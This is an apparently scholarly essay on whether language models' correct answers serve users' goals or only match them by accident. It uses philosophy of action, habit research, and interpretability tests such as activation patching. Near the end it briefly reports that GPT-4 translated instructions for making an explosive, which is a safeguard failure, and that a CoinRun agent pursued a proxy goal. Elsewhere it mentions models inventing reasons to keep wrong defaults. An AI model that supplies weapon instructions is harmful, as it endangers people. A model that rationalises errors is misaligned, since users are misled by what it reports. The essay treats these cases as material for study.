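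Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and some argue that rival theories have parallel problems. Tännsjö (2009) argues in *On deviant causal chains* that nobody needs a general criterion of deviance. Even without such a criterion, we can compare accidental matches with the climber by asking whether the goal caused the answer and whether a different goal would have led to a suitably different answer.

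### Four kinds of accidental match

Suppose someone who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash five kilometres away. The goal requires driving, which is also the usual advice for that distance. A model could answer "drive" in at least four ways without the goal settling the answer.

| Kind of match | What the stated goal does | Is it deviance? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle goal | The model represents it, but it has no effect on the answer | No |
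| Triggered recall | Its wording calls up a memorised "drive" | Only in a loose sense |
| Shared influence | It favours driving, but the distance would have been enough | No |
| Lucky disruption | It upsets the reasoning, and the model falls back on "drive" | Yes, if the model has adopted the goal |

A model can carry information about a goal that doesn't guide its answer. For example, a probe, a small program trained to predict some feature of the prompt from a model's internal activity, might detect the user's wish for a clean car even if that wish had no effect on the answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) treats carrying information and affecting behaviour as separate conditions on representing the world. If erasing the information leaves the answer and its probability unchanged, the goal was *idle*.

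An idle goal is like Larry's wish for cream soda, which fits the trip but doesn't cause it. No causal chain runs from the goal to the answer, so there is no chain that could be deviant. The match fails the causal theory's basic requirement that the goal cause the answer, and deviance is a problem only for cases that meet that requirement.

In *triggered recall*, the goal does have an effect. If a model has memorised "drive" as the answer to the famous car-wash question, the words that state the goal help it recall that answer.

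This case looks more like the climber's, but the causal chain may start from the wording instead of the goal. A model might recall "drive" in response to the words "car wash" and "walk or drive" without representing what the user wants. In that case, the goal is not part of the causal chain, just as an idle goal is not.

If a representation of the goal does trigger the recall, the case is closer to the climber's. But language models ordinarily produce answers by recall, and recall can serve a goal well. A doctor who remembers which drug treats an illness doesn't prescribe it by accident. Triggered recall is accidental only because the model would give the same answer when the goal required a different one. If the user's car were already at the car wash and had to be collected, the model would still say "drive". The model is insensitive to what the goal requires, but its recall hasn't broken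 down the way the climber's grip did.

*Shared influence* covers cases where the goal makes the right answer more likely, but the default would have produced it anyway. In the car-wash tests at different distances, for example, the need for the car made walking less likely in all seven open models but did not determine the answer. Over a long enough distance, a model would recommend driving with or without that need.

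If Larry went to the barber for both the haircut and the soda, and either wish alone was strong enough to get him there, taking away one wish would not stop the trip. It would be wrong to conclude that neither wish was a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that some philosophers use to identify reasons without appealing to causes. On this test, Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, and not because it is delicious, if she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefits. The test works well when one reason is decisive, but not when either would have been enough, as in Larry's case.

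When the goal and a default both influence the answer, that isn't causal deviance, because the goal favours driving for the right reason, which is that the car has to be there. Chen ends by suggesting that intentions may bias people's movements instead of producing them. If so, intentions normally work as one influence among several. It also matters whether the goal's influence is enough to decide the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the need for the car was enough at ten metres, so its answer there didn't match the goal by accident.

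### The closest case to the climber

In *Lucky disruption*, a constructed case, a model is asked how someone should travel five kilometres, without being told why. The prompt mentions that the person has a free afternoon and a doctor's advice to walk more, and the model reasons its way to "walk". In a second version, the prompt adds that the trip is to have the car washed. The model starts comparing kinds of car wash, stops considering the journey, runs out of space to reason and gives its usual answer for five kilometres, "drive". This answer happens to be right because the car has to be there.

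Both parts of this story have appeared in experiments: models returned to memorised answers in those by Fu and colleagues, and long reasoning drifted away from a simple answer in those by Gema and colleagues. But both sets of experiments used irrelevant material. A goal is never a distractor, so the results don't show that stating a goal would have this effect.

The causal chain closely follows the climber's. The goal causes a breakdown, the breakdown causes the answer, and the answer fits the goal. Without the goal, the model would have said "walk", so the goal made a difference. But the answer didn't depend on the need to bring the car. If the car had already been at the car wash, the same breakdown would have produced the same "drive", which would have been wrong.

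The content of a goal can affect the model's answer without guiding it, so an experiment that only shows that the goal's wording matters can't rule out lucky disruption. This counts against the idea that such a case is deviant because the goal's content plays no part in it. Markus Schlosser argued along these lines about the climber in 2007. He held that an intention must cause an action in virtue of its content, and that nervousness breaks the link because it isn't about anything. Di Nucci replies that the climber is nervous precisely because of what he intends. An intention to have a drink after the climb would hardly have made him lose his grip. Likewise, a goal of buying bread would not have led the model to compare car washes.

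The comparison has two weak points. First, the climber's hands merely go slack, but the model still produces an answer. If a model answers questions intentionally, "drive" may be an intentional answer even though it serves the goal of getting the car washed only by accident. On Keil's account, basic deviance leaves no intentional action under any description, so lucky disruption would not quite qualify. Second, the climber's intention is his own, whereas the goal in the prompt is the user's, so the case is strictly deviance only if the model has in some way adopted that goal.

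### Is an accidental match a goal-directed action?

Whether or not it is deviant, an accidental match might fail to be an action directed at the user's goal. The argument can be set out in four lines:

1. An answer is an action directed at a goal only if the goal guides it.
2. A goal guides an answer only if the process that produced the answer would, within some range, have produced a different one if the goal had required it.
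3. In an accidental match, the process would not have done so.
4. Therefore, an accidental match is not an action directed at that goal.

By definition, the goal does not guide an accidental match, so the conclusion follows from the first line alone. The second and third lines give a way to recognise when that guidance is missing.

The climber case supports the requirement of guidance. The requirement also doesn't depend on the causal theory, since Di Nucci rejects that theory and still puts control at the centre of action. The main objection comes from habits. Someone who takes the usual turning on the way to work seems to act intentionally, even if no thought of the destination guided that turn.

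The account of guidance in the second line needs the words "within some range", because nobody's control is perfect. A person who can whistle only one note still whistles it intentionally, even though the same note would come out if they intended a higher one. A model shouldn't have to cope with every goal either, but it is unclear how wide the range must be. A model might switch its answer when the car is already at the car wash, yet answer wrongly when the user wants to show the car to a buyer there. Its original answer would then count as guided only if the required range is narrow enough to exclude the second case.

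The filter that blocks all other answers causes a different problem for this line, because the final answer could not have changed however carefully the model worked it out. The natural repair is to ask what the model's own process would have done without outside interference. That requires a boundary between the model and its surroundings, which is fairly easy to draw when the filter is separate but harder when developers have trained the restriction into the model.

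The third line is hard to establish for any particular answer, because guidance can be invisible, as Frankfurt's coasting driver shows. A model might recall the usual answer and keep it because nothing in the prompt counts against it, but be ready to correct it if something did. That answer would be guided even though it came from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro may sometimes work like this, since it had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered versions. So showing that a model recalled an answer doesn't prove that the answer matched the goal by accident.

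Finally, the conclusion applies only to the goal that the answer fits by accident. The person who alerts the burglar still turned on the light intentionally. Likewise, the answer could be directed at another goal, such as giving users the kind of answer they tend to like.

### Did training make the match less of an accident?

A natural reply is that the model has its default because the default usually serves goals like the user's, so it is hardly an accident when the default serves such a goal again. For example, people recommend driving for five-kilometre trips because driving usually suits the traveller, and the model learned this advice in training.

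Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories that would support such a reply. In these theories, an inner state gets its function, and therefore its meaning, from what natural selection preserved it for. For example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helped them catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similarly selective because it keeps the network settings that reduce errors. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the settings in a direction that reduces errors, but in their view this difference doesn't affect whether the results have functions.

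The reply does show that a default can suit many goals for a good reason. Suppose that "drive" is the right advice for 95 out of 100 five-kilometre trips (an invented figure). The model's success over all 100 is no coincidence, because its training explains it. But the same training also explains the five failures. A toad that snaps at a black pellet instead of a fly is likewise doing what selection prepared it to do.

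The reply therefore explains why the model has the rule, but not whether the user's goal played any part in applying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant distinction. It is no accident that a burning house is later burnt, or that there is a letter after someone has been writing one. On one influential view, the writing is intentional because the writer's own idea of what they are doing secures the connection between the writing and the letter. Training can reliably connect a default to the goals it suits, as fire connects a burning house to a burnt one, even if the goal in the prompt plays no part in producing the answer. The match is then accidental in relation to that goal, even if it would not surprise anyone who knows how the model was trained.

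How much the reply explains also depends on the default. It explains most about learned rules of thumb, which exist because they fit so many cases. A memorised answer fits its original question for a good reason, but in the version of the feathers riddle where the shop sends a kilogram of each, the old answer is right only because of the shop's rule about quantities. The reply explains least about a preference for the letter A in multiple-choice tests, because no letter fits the goal across questions in general.

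It may also matter what training selects for. If a model acquired a default while learning to predict text, that default's function may be to say what people usually say, whether or not that helps. Later training that rewards correct or popular answers comes closer to selecting for what the reply needs, but it also rewards lucky answers.

### Do language models have goals or intentions at all?

The comparison with the climber assumes that a model can have something like an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein think models clearly represent the world but leave open whether models have intentions.

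One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or pictures of the board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The model played equally well when the researchers left out of its training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Goldstein and Levinstein use these results against the claim that models merely memorise. They answer that general claim well, but a model that can generalise may still answer a particular question from memory. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention research suggesting that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which would make its skill look more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

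On intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Coding agents, which are models that write software over many steps, provide the strongest support for saying that language models have them. These agents divide a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and change course when something fails. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and they start each session without memories of the last. A small change in wording can also make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein think may be the most serious objection.

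They suggest two possible answers to that objection, with different consequences for accidental matches. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. If the agent's goal is to get the car washed, a "drive" that comes from habit isn't directed at that goal. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the model's varied behaviour. Giving the usual answer could be a sensible way to please people, so the same "drive" might be fully guided by that goal yet match the user's own goal only by accident.

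Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. He distinguishes *intrinsic* intentionality, where a thought is about something for the thinker, from *derived* intentionality, where people supply the meaning. We can read the temperature from a thermometer, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and he thinks the same is true of a model's words. He argues that sampling tokens from a probability distribution adds variety but not choice, and that generating several lines of reasoning and picking one is still statistical selection. He also rejects the view that a model need only be usefully described as having beliefs, because the description doesn't make those beliefs mean anything to the model.

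Keshet's argument is strong against anyone who infers choice from randomness. It is less convincing where he contrasts statistical correlations with control that responds to reasons, because a statistical process might respond to reasons very well. In the paired car-wash-style scenarios of CORE-100, the best models usually changed their answer when the reason for it disappeared. Keshet can reply that they didn't recognise it *as* a reason, but guidance requires much less than that. His description of training also covers only learning to predict existing text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage weakens the case for treating models purely as predictors of text, though it doesn't show that their words mean anything to them.

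Whether a goal guided an answer is a separate question from whose goal it was. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) bases its definition of agency in AI systems on Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. It counts a system as an agent if an objective of the system's own actually organises its behaviour. When the objective comes from the prompt, the prompt and the training are enough to explain what the model does, so even an answer perfectly guided by that objective is no evidence that the model has goals of its own.

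*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a more modest definition of intention that is meant to apply to language models, although the paper acknowledges that ascribing intentions to AI is contentious. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose a model recommends driving to a car wash 50 metres away, and the user adds that the staff will collect the car if its owner arrives on foot. If the model recommended driving in order to get the car there, walking should now seem just as good, but if it recommended driving out of habit, it will still prefer driving. On this definition, the habitual answer didn't involve an intention to get the car there, even if the model's other answers do involve intentions.

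If models have no goals or intentions in any sense, some of the preceding argument no longer matters. Lucky disruption is then only analogous to the climber's case, because no intention starts the causal chain. Accidental matches would also trivially not be goal-directed actions, because no answer a model gives would be one, even an answer it works out correctly.

The difference between a guided answer and an accidental match would remain, however, because it concerns how the answer depends on the prompt, not what the prompt means to the model. Keshet's thermometer shows this. A working thermometer and one jammed at 22°C give the same reading in a room at 22°C. Neither understands temperature, but only the working one's reading will change when the room's temperature does.

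## Do human habits show that an unguided default can still be intentional?

People tie their shoes, lock the front door and drive home while thinking about something else, and we still consider these actions intentional. This is a good objection to the argument that an answer isn't directed at a goal unless the goal guides it. If people can act intentionally out of habit, perhaps a model can also pursue a user's goal by giving its default answer. But the objection works only if the person is ready to correct the habit when it stops serving the goal.

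### When a habit takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 *slips*, actions people didn't intend. In one type, the *capture error*, a familiar habit replaces the intended action. For example, someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went on "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". In an example from the psychologist James Reason, someone going to get the car out stopped on the way to put on boots and a gardening jacket. Reason thought these errors were more likely when the habit was frequent and recent, especially if the person's mind was on something else.

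Despite its name, a capture error is more like a fallback than capture by a distractor. The person's thoughts may have nothing to do with gardening, but they leave less attention for the task, so the person follows the habit.

Norman explains this with a theory of stored routines. An intention activates a set of routines, and each one starts when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. His drive home from the university needs little thought because each turn triggers the next. To go to the fish shop, he has to add one new turn to this route. If the routine for that turn isn't active enough when he reaches the junction, he follows his usual route and arrives home without any fish.

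*Distraction and action slips in an everyday task* (Botvinick, 2005) describes a similar idea, that routine tasks depend on occasional checks. Someone who puts sugar in their coffee twice has failed to check whether it was already in. On this view, distraction does harm mainly by making people miss these checks.

### The water jars

Habits also affect how people solve problems, as the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942. He asked people to imagine three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice:

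127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Bilalic and McLeod (2014) write that people who had solved several problems with the same method failed to see a much simpler one. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. In a later problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only the simple method works (28 − 3), because the practised one gives 42.

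In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave these problems to 81 students after different amounts of practice with the long method.

| Practice problems | Used the simple method on both of the first two problems where either works (%) | Solved the problem where only the simple method works (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 95 |
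| 1 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 75 |
| 40 | 7 | 43 |

Luchins had reported that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. This roughly held for the choice of method, which changed sharply after a single practice problem. But students began to fail the problem that the long method couldn't solve only after much more practice. The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough.

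Of the 81 students, 79 solved both problems where either method works, so a teacher who saw only those answers couldn't have told who would fail the next problem.

Still, the students chose a method to reach a target, and they could check whether it gave the right amount. A student who failed the last problem may have noticed that the long method gave the wrong amount, 42, but been unable to think of another method. The experiment shows that practice can narrow the options people consider, but not that they stop caring whether the method works. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the warning "Don't be blind" helped more than half of Luchins's participants.

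### Two drivers on the same road

Norman's trip to the fish shop suggests a better test of the objection. Suppose Helen and Peter work in the same building and live in the same street. One evening Helen means to stop at the fish shop, and Peter means to go straight home. Both start daydreaming, make the same turns and arrive home, but only Helen has made a slip, because she had meant to stop on the way.

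The difference doesn't show in their movements, and Helen may not feel it either until something reminds her about the fish. In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya compares slips to illusions, which seem just like the real thing to the person having them.

Peter's case is plausible. Idiolect's *Second-order action slips* (2009), a post on a psychology blog, describes doing the right thing in the absent-minded state that usually produces slips. The writer would suddenly notice what he was doing, think "Oh no what have I done!", and then realise he had done nothing wrong.

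Most people would probably say that Peter drove home intentionally, since he set out to go home and did. It is hard to explain why his drive was intentional without implying that Helen's was too.

### Being ready to step in

One explanation draws on Harry Frankfurt's example of a coasting driver, who guides the car just by being ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control. He needs it to be passive because he wants to define action in terms of control, and the definition would be circular if controlling the car were itself an action.

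On this view, Peter drives home intentionally because he would brake for a fallen tree and then find another way home. His daydream doesn't matter as long as he would still notice the tree.

But readiness to intervene can't be enough on its own to make a movement intentional. Suppose a physiotherapist raises a patient's arm, and the patient is ready and able to stop the movement at any moment. The physiotherapist is still the one raising the arm.

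In "Automatic Actions" (2011), Di Nucci argued that people can act without any conscious or unconscious thought of their goal. He also proposed that someone does a thing intentionally only if we could reasonably expect them to know or find out that they are doing it. He imagines phoning Tom's number after the phone company has given it to Tim overnight. He doesn't phone Tim intentionally, because nobody could expect him to know about the change.

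This condition doesn't exclude the physiotherapist case, since the patient knows the arm is going up. It also gives the wrong result for ordinary mistakes. Someone who means to make Irish Breakfast tea might spoon Darjeeling into the pot from a clearly labelled tin. They could easily have noticed and stopped, so the condition implies that they made Darjeeling intentionally. Likewise, Helen could have noticed that she was passing the shop and turned round, but she didn't drive past it intentionally.

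Helen and Peter differ in what they meant to do. Peter wants to go home and is ready to correct anything that stops him from getting there. Readiness therefore has to be readiness to protect a particular goal. This brings back the intention that Di Nucci hoped to leave out of the definition, although that intention need not cause each turn of the wheel.

Elizabeth Anscombe's theory of action supports the same conclusion for a different reason. She held that people acting intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. If a passenger asked Peter where he was going, he would correctly say "home". Helen might say "to the fish shop", and her mistake would be in her driving, not in her idea of what she was doing.

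### Habits in the service of an intention

Amaya gives habits a larger role in *Out of Habit*, where he defines a habit as a disposition to carry out an intention in a way that the person has rehearsed and that has worked before. If Peter's usual route became a habit because it got him home, following it is one way of acting on his intention to go home, even if he doesn't think about the route.

Amaya's main example is a fatal slip. In 2009 the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot Oscar Grant on a station platform in Oakland, California. Mehserle had warned that he would use his taser, but he drew his gun. Prosecutors argued that the killing was intentional, and the defence called it an accident. Amaya accepts that Mehserle meant to use the taser, but denies that the shooting was a mere accident, because Mehserle intentionally drew the weapon from the holster on his right side and pulled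 the trigger.

According to Amaya, this wasn't a case of causal deviance either. The climber's grip loosened because of nerves, not because he was following a plan, but Mehserle's intention to use a taser shaped much of what he did. He moved back, which fits a taser because it doesn't work at very close range. He fired once, although police officers learn to fire a gun two or three times. But the intention didn't settle every detail, and a routine he had rehearsed for many hours filled one in wrongly. Amaya calls this *under-specification*.

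The objection is most persuasive here, because default answers are under-specified in much the same way. A model that recommends driving for every five-kilometre trip would give a different kind of answer to someone who asked for a recipe. Its answer depends on the user wanting travel advice, but not on the car having to be at the car wash. If models can have intentions at all, the model might intentionally give travel advice without intentionally getting the car washed, just as Mehserle intentionally drew a weapon without intentionally drawing his gun.

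In *Oops! I Did it Again*, Mylopoulos (2021) agrees that slips partly follow the person's intention but thinks that dispositions don't explain enough. She looks for the representations behind those dispositions, called *motor schemas*. A motor schema stores the general form of an action, such as reaching for a carton, and leaves details like distance and force open. Attention supplies some of those details and keeps the right schema active. On her account, a distracted person can pour orange juice instead of milk over their cereal because the schema for reaching and pouring still runs but has the wrong carton as its target.

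The two accounts are compatible, since a stored schema could be what gives someone the disposition. But they require different evidence when applied to models. We can observe a disposition in a model's behaviour, but we would have to look inside the model to find out whether it has anything like a schema for a certain goal.

Amaya also argues that when a person's habits and beliefs would lead to the same action, its success doesn't show which of them guided it. Peter got home, but that doesn't show whether he was following his knowledge of the route or just the habit. A right answer from a model leaves the same uncertainty about what produced it.

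### How much readiness is enough?

Peter was as distracted as Helen, so he would probably have missed the shop too if he had meant to stop there. His intention may therefore seem not to have guided the drive, because he would have made the same turns with a different intention.

Frankfurt's account avoids this conclusion because it requires only that Peter would respond to threats to the goal he actually has, as he would by going round a fallen tree. The answer is less clear on an account that depends on what he would have done with a different intention. He would probably have driven another way if he had set out for the airport, but not if he had set out for the fish shop, so the answer depends on how wide a range of intentions we consider.

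Either way, the objection succeeds against an overly strict idea of guidance. Peter doesn't have to think about his goal at each junction or have perfect control, but he does have to stay ready to correct the habit. If he would have kept driving into the fallen tree, we would say he had fallen asleep or lost control, even though he had driven the route successfully before.

Norman says such correction requires comparing what the person expects with what is happening and finding a difference. The comparison is hard because an intention like "go home" is much more general than the movements that carry it out. One person poured orange juice into a coffee mug and drank it, and noticed the slip only when she wanted coffee.

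People catch many of their slips, sometimes just before they happen. *Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies how people noticed nearly 600 errors in a diary study. But people can't record errors they never notice, so a diary can't show how often correction fails.

### Do models correct their defaults?

Altered puzzles test this readiness fairly directly, because many of them keep the goal and change the circumstances. In the boat problem that Yan and colleagues used, the solver still has to find the time for the return trip, but the boat now drifts downstream, so the old answer is no longer correct. Similarly, Peter's usual road no longer gets him to his destination when a tree blocks it. OpenAI's o1 still gave the old answer to the boat problem, and it often failed an altered problem on all five attempts.

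A single failure doesn't prove that a model isn't ready to correct its default, since people who are ready to correct their habits also slip. But repeated failures on the same question suggest that this readiness is missing or ineffective for that question. Other models do much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, solved most of the altered riddles even though it had memorised many of the originals. It may have recalled the old answers and rejected them, or it may not have relied on recall at all.

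According to Amaya, human slips are unusually easy to prevent, because someone who becomes aware of a slip just before making it can usually stop. He contrasts this with the colour-naming Stroop task, where people who know about the problem still make mistakes or slow down because they can't help reading the word.

Awareness seems to help some models much less. When Jang and colleagues turned on long reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the model often noted the change in a puzzle but then reasoned back to the old solution.

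These failures resemble a different human error, clinging to a false belief. Amaya notes that people who slip, as Helen did on her drive home, recognise the mistake at once, whereas people who cling to a false belief often reinterpret the evidence or invent a further assumption to protect it. The reasoning model that called the infertile rabbits *temporarily* infertile did something similar, as did the one that argued that three days without food would make lions harmless.

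This is a reason not to treat every default answer like an absent-minded habit. Peter's habit is harmless partly because he would give it up as soon as he noticed a problem. A model that detects the problem but generates a reason to keep the default lacks that kind of control, at least for that question.

### Where the comparison fails

Practice has somewhat similar effects in people and models. More practice with the long water-jar method made students worse at the problem it couldn't solve, and models did worse on altered riddles when they had memorised the originals more thoroughly. But the students had practised for only a few minutes and knew what they were practising for. Peter's route became a habit because it repeatedly took him where he wanted to go. A model's preference for the letter A has no comparable history, so even on Amaya's account it wouldn't be a way of carrying out an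 intention.

The causes of the lapse may also differ. Helen misses the shop because her mind is on something else. A short altered puzzle contains nothing to distract a model, so the model's failure can't be absent-mindedness in the ordinary sense. A prompt with a long distractor is closer to Helen's situation, although a model's attention weights differ from a person's attention.

Driving also takes time, so the driver has repeated chances to correct a mistake. A model that answers with a single word has no such chance. Written reasoning gives it more opportunities, and models sometimes use them. In one of Jo's car wash trials, Claude switched from "walk" to "drive", which looks a lot like noticing a slip while making it.

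Finally, Helen will discover her mistake when she gets home and finds no fish. A chatbot that gives one answer usually gets no information about what happened next unless the user writes back. A coding agent that tests its own work is more like Helen, because a failed test can show that its usual solution hasn't worked.

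## What would show that the goal guided the answer?

A model that recommends driving to a car wash five kilometres away may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may recommend driving for any trip of that length. Researchers can try to tell which by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity while it answers. Every test leaves some explanations open, so it helps to know in advance which ones.

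### Changing the prompt

The most direct test changes the goal and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the car is already at the car wash and its owner wants to collect it. There is no car at home to drive, so the owner should walk. If a model still recommends driving, it isn't responding to what the goal requires. If it switches to walking, it is responding to something in the new wording, although that could be just the word "collect".

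Another test keeps the goal and changes the cue that triggers the default, such as the distance to the car wash. If it is 50 metres away, the usual advice is to walk, but the car still has to get there. A model that still recommends driving when the distance changes isn't relying on the distance, but it could be repeating a memorised answer to the famous question.

*The Model Says Walk* ran a similar test on its seven open models, masking, neutralising or contradicting either the distance or the goal in the car-wash question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal had smaller effects, in inconsistent directions. The effect of the distance was 8.7 to 38 times that of the goal when the new text contradicted the old, but only 1.2 to 19 times when the new text was neutral. A single edit can therefore give a misleading idea of how much a goal matters.

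Removing a distractor is informative when the default is wrong, because the model may then give the right answer. When the default is right, the model gives the same answer with or without the distractor, so removing it shows nothing unless the goal also changes. If the model adapts to the new goal only when there is no distractor, the distractor was probably stopping the goal from guiding the answer.

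### Moving a goal from one prompt to another

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs of a model, and the feathers-and-steel riddle can illustrate them. A customer orders a kilogram of feathers and a pound of steel, but the shop sends a kilogram of each. Two prompts give these facts and differ only in the question:

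- Prompt A: Which is heavier, the feathers sent or the steel sent? (They weigh the same.)
- Prompt B: Which is heavier, the feathers ordered or the steel ordered? (The feathers.)

The test then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on prompt B and record its vectors at every layer. The model should answer "the feathers".
2. Run it on prompt A. It should answer "They weigh the same".
3. Run it on prompt A again, but overwrite the vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the same place in prompt B. Let the later layers continue from there.

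If the answer moves towards "the feathers", the new vector carried information about the difference between the prompts, and the later layers used it. If nothing changes, that information may be somewhere else, so researchers repeat the test at many layers and tokens. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the size of the effect with a formula that here becomes

effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_A) / (ℓ_B − ℓ_A)

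where ℓ is the logit of the answer "the feathers" in each run. If this logit is 2 for prompt A, 10 for prompt B and 8 after patching (invented figures), the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

The location of the patch matters a great deal. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used two prompts that differed in one word, "linguist" or "actor". Patching worked at the changed word in early layers, but at the last token in late layers. Replacing the vector for "sent" at the very start is almost the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the last token's vector near the end may just copy a finished answer.

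A third prompt could show whether a patch moved the goal or the answer. In prompt C, the customer orders a *pound* of feathers and a *kilogram* of steel, the shop again sends a kilogram of each, and the question is about what the shop sent. If a vector from prompt B carries the goal of comparing what the customer ordered, the patched model should apply it to the new order and output "the steel". If the vector carries the finished answer, the output should be "the feathers". If it carries neither, or the later layers don't use it, the output should still be that they weigh the same.

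None of this works on a model that gives the riddle's usual answer to both A and B, because there is then no different answer to transfer from B. But changing the question has then already shown that the goal didn't guide the answer.

### Five structures and what they predict

The goal of getting the car washed could be related to the answer "drive" in at least five ways. It could guide the answer, have no effect on it, or merely trigger a memorised "drive". It could add a fixed weight in favour of driving, whatever the distance. Or the model could start from the usual advice for the distance, which the goal corrects only when the two conflict. The table gives the expected answers when the original prompt puts the car wash five kilometres away.

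| Role of the goal | New goal: collect the car (correct answer: walk) | New distance: 50 metres (correct answer: drive) | Patch in the goal of collecting the car | Erase the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the answer | Walk | Drive | Walk | Unclear, unless a default takes over |
| Idle | Drive | Walk | Drive, equally likely | Drive, equally likely |
| Triggers recall | Drive | Drive | Drive | Recall may fail |
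| Adds a fixed weight | Drive, but less likely | Walk, unless the weight is large | Drive, but less likely | Drive, but less likely |
| Corrects a default | Walk | Drive | Walk | Drive, equally likely |

Changing the goal and the distance produces three patterns of answers. Triggered recall and a large fixed weight both give "drive" each time. An idle goal and a small fixed weight both give "drive" and then "walk". Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can distinguish between explanations that give the same answers. If the goal adds a weight, changing the goal should make "drive" less likely, which wouldn't happen with an idle goal. The distance should also affect how likely "drive" is, which it wouldn't if the model were recalling a memorised answer.

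A guiding goal and a standing correction both give the right answer to the two new prompts, and patching doesn't separate them either, but erasing the goal might. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to erase information by setting a token's vector to zero and leaving the others unchanged. But if a model loses its goal and then falls back on "drive", the two structures look alike again. The difference between them matters less than it may seem, because a default that the goal would correct if it were wrong also counts as guided on Frankfurt's account of the coasting driver.

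### What would the model have answered?

All of these tests assume that we can find out what a model would have answered to a different prompt. The obvious method is to run the model on that prompt, and *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) examines when this is justified. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always produces the same answer, and the method works. But models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so the second run differs from the first in more than the prompt.

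A simplified version of one of his examples shows the problem. Suppose a model answers "drive" half the time when the car needs washing and half the time when the owner has to collect it. The computer's random numbers could be connected to the answers in two very different ways:

- Half of the random numbers give "drive" for washing and "walk" for collecting, and the other half do the reverse.
- Half of the random numbers give "drive" for both goals, and the other half give "walk" for both.

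If the model answers "drive" to the washing question, then with the same random numbers it would certainly have answered "walk" to the other question in the first case and "drive" in the second. Ordinary runs can't distinguish the two cases, however many there are, because in both cases the model answers "drive" half the time for each goal. Selectivity, the difference between the rates of "drive" for the two goals, is therefore zero in both.

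Beckers argues that we should treat a model's sampling as truly random and ignore how the computer generates its random numbers. Otherwise, what the model would have said could depend on irrelevant details such as the time of day. On his view, the right method is to run the model again on the new prompt. This gives a set of probabilities, so we shouldn't expect a definite fact about what one particular answer would have been. Tests of whether a goal guided an answer are better understood as tests of how the goal changes the probabilities of the answers.

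### A formal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a formal version of its definition of intention, which asks whether another action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Let π be what the agent does, π̂ something else it could have done, and U a measure of how good the result is for the agent. Leaving out some details, the agent intended the outcomes Y if

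E[U given π] ≤ E[U given π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

where E is the expected value and Y is the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds.

Suppose that having the car at the car wash is worth 10 to a model and that driving is worth -1 (invented figures). Recommending driving is then worth 9, and recommending walking is normally worth 0. If the car were certain to get there anyway, recommending walking would be worth 10, so the model would switch to it. This means the model intended to get the car there. Now suppose that another model gives the right answer by accident, because giving the usual advice, here to drive, is worth 1 to it and anything else is worth 0. It would still recommend driving if the car were certain to get there anyway, so it did not intend to get the car there.

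Nobody can observe U directly in a language model, so the paper also gives a behavioural version of the definition. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. One of the paper's examples closely resembles an accidental match. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent reliably got the coin, but when they put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level. By this definition, it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

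The behavioural test is harder to apply to language models, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed also changes the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The paper suggests that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

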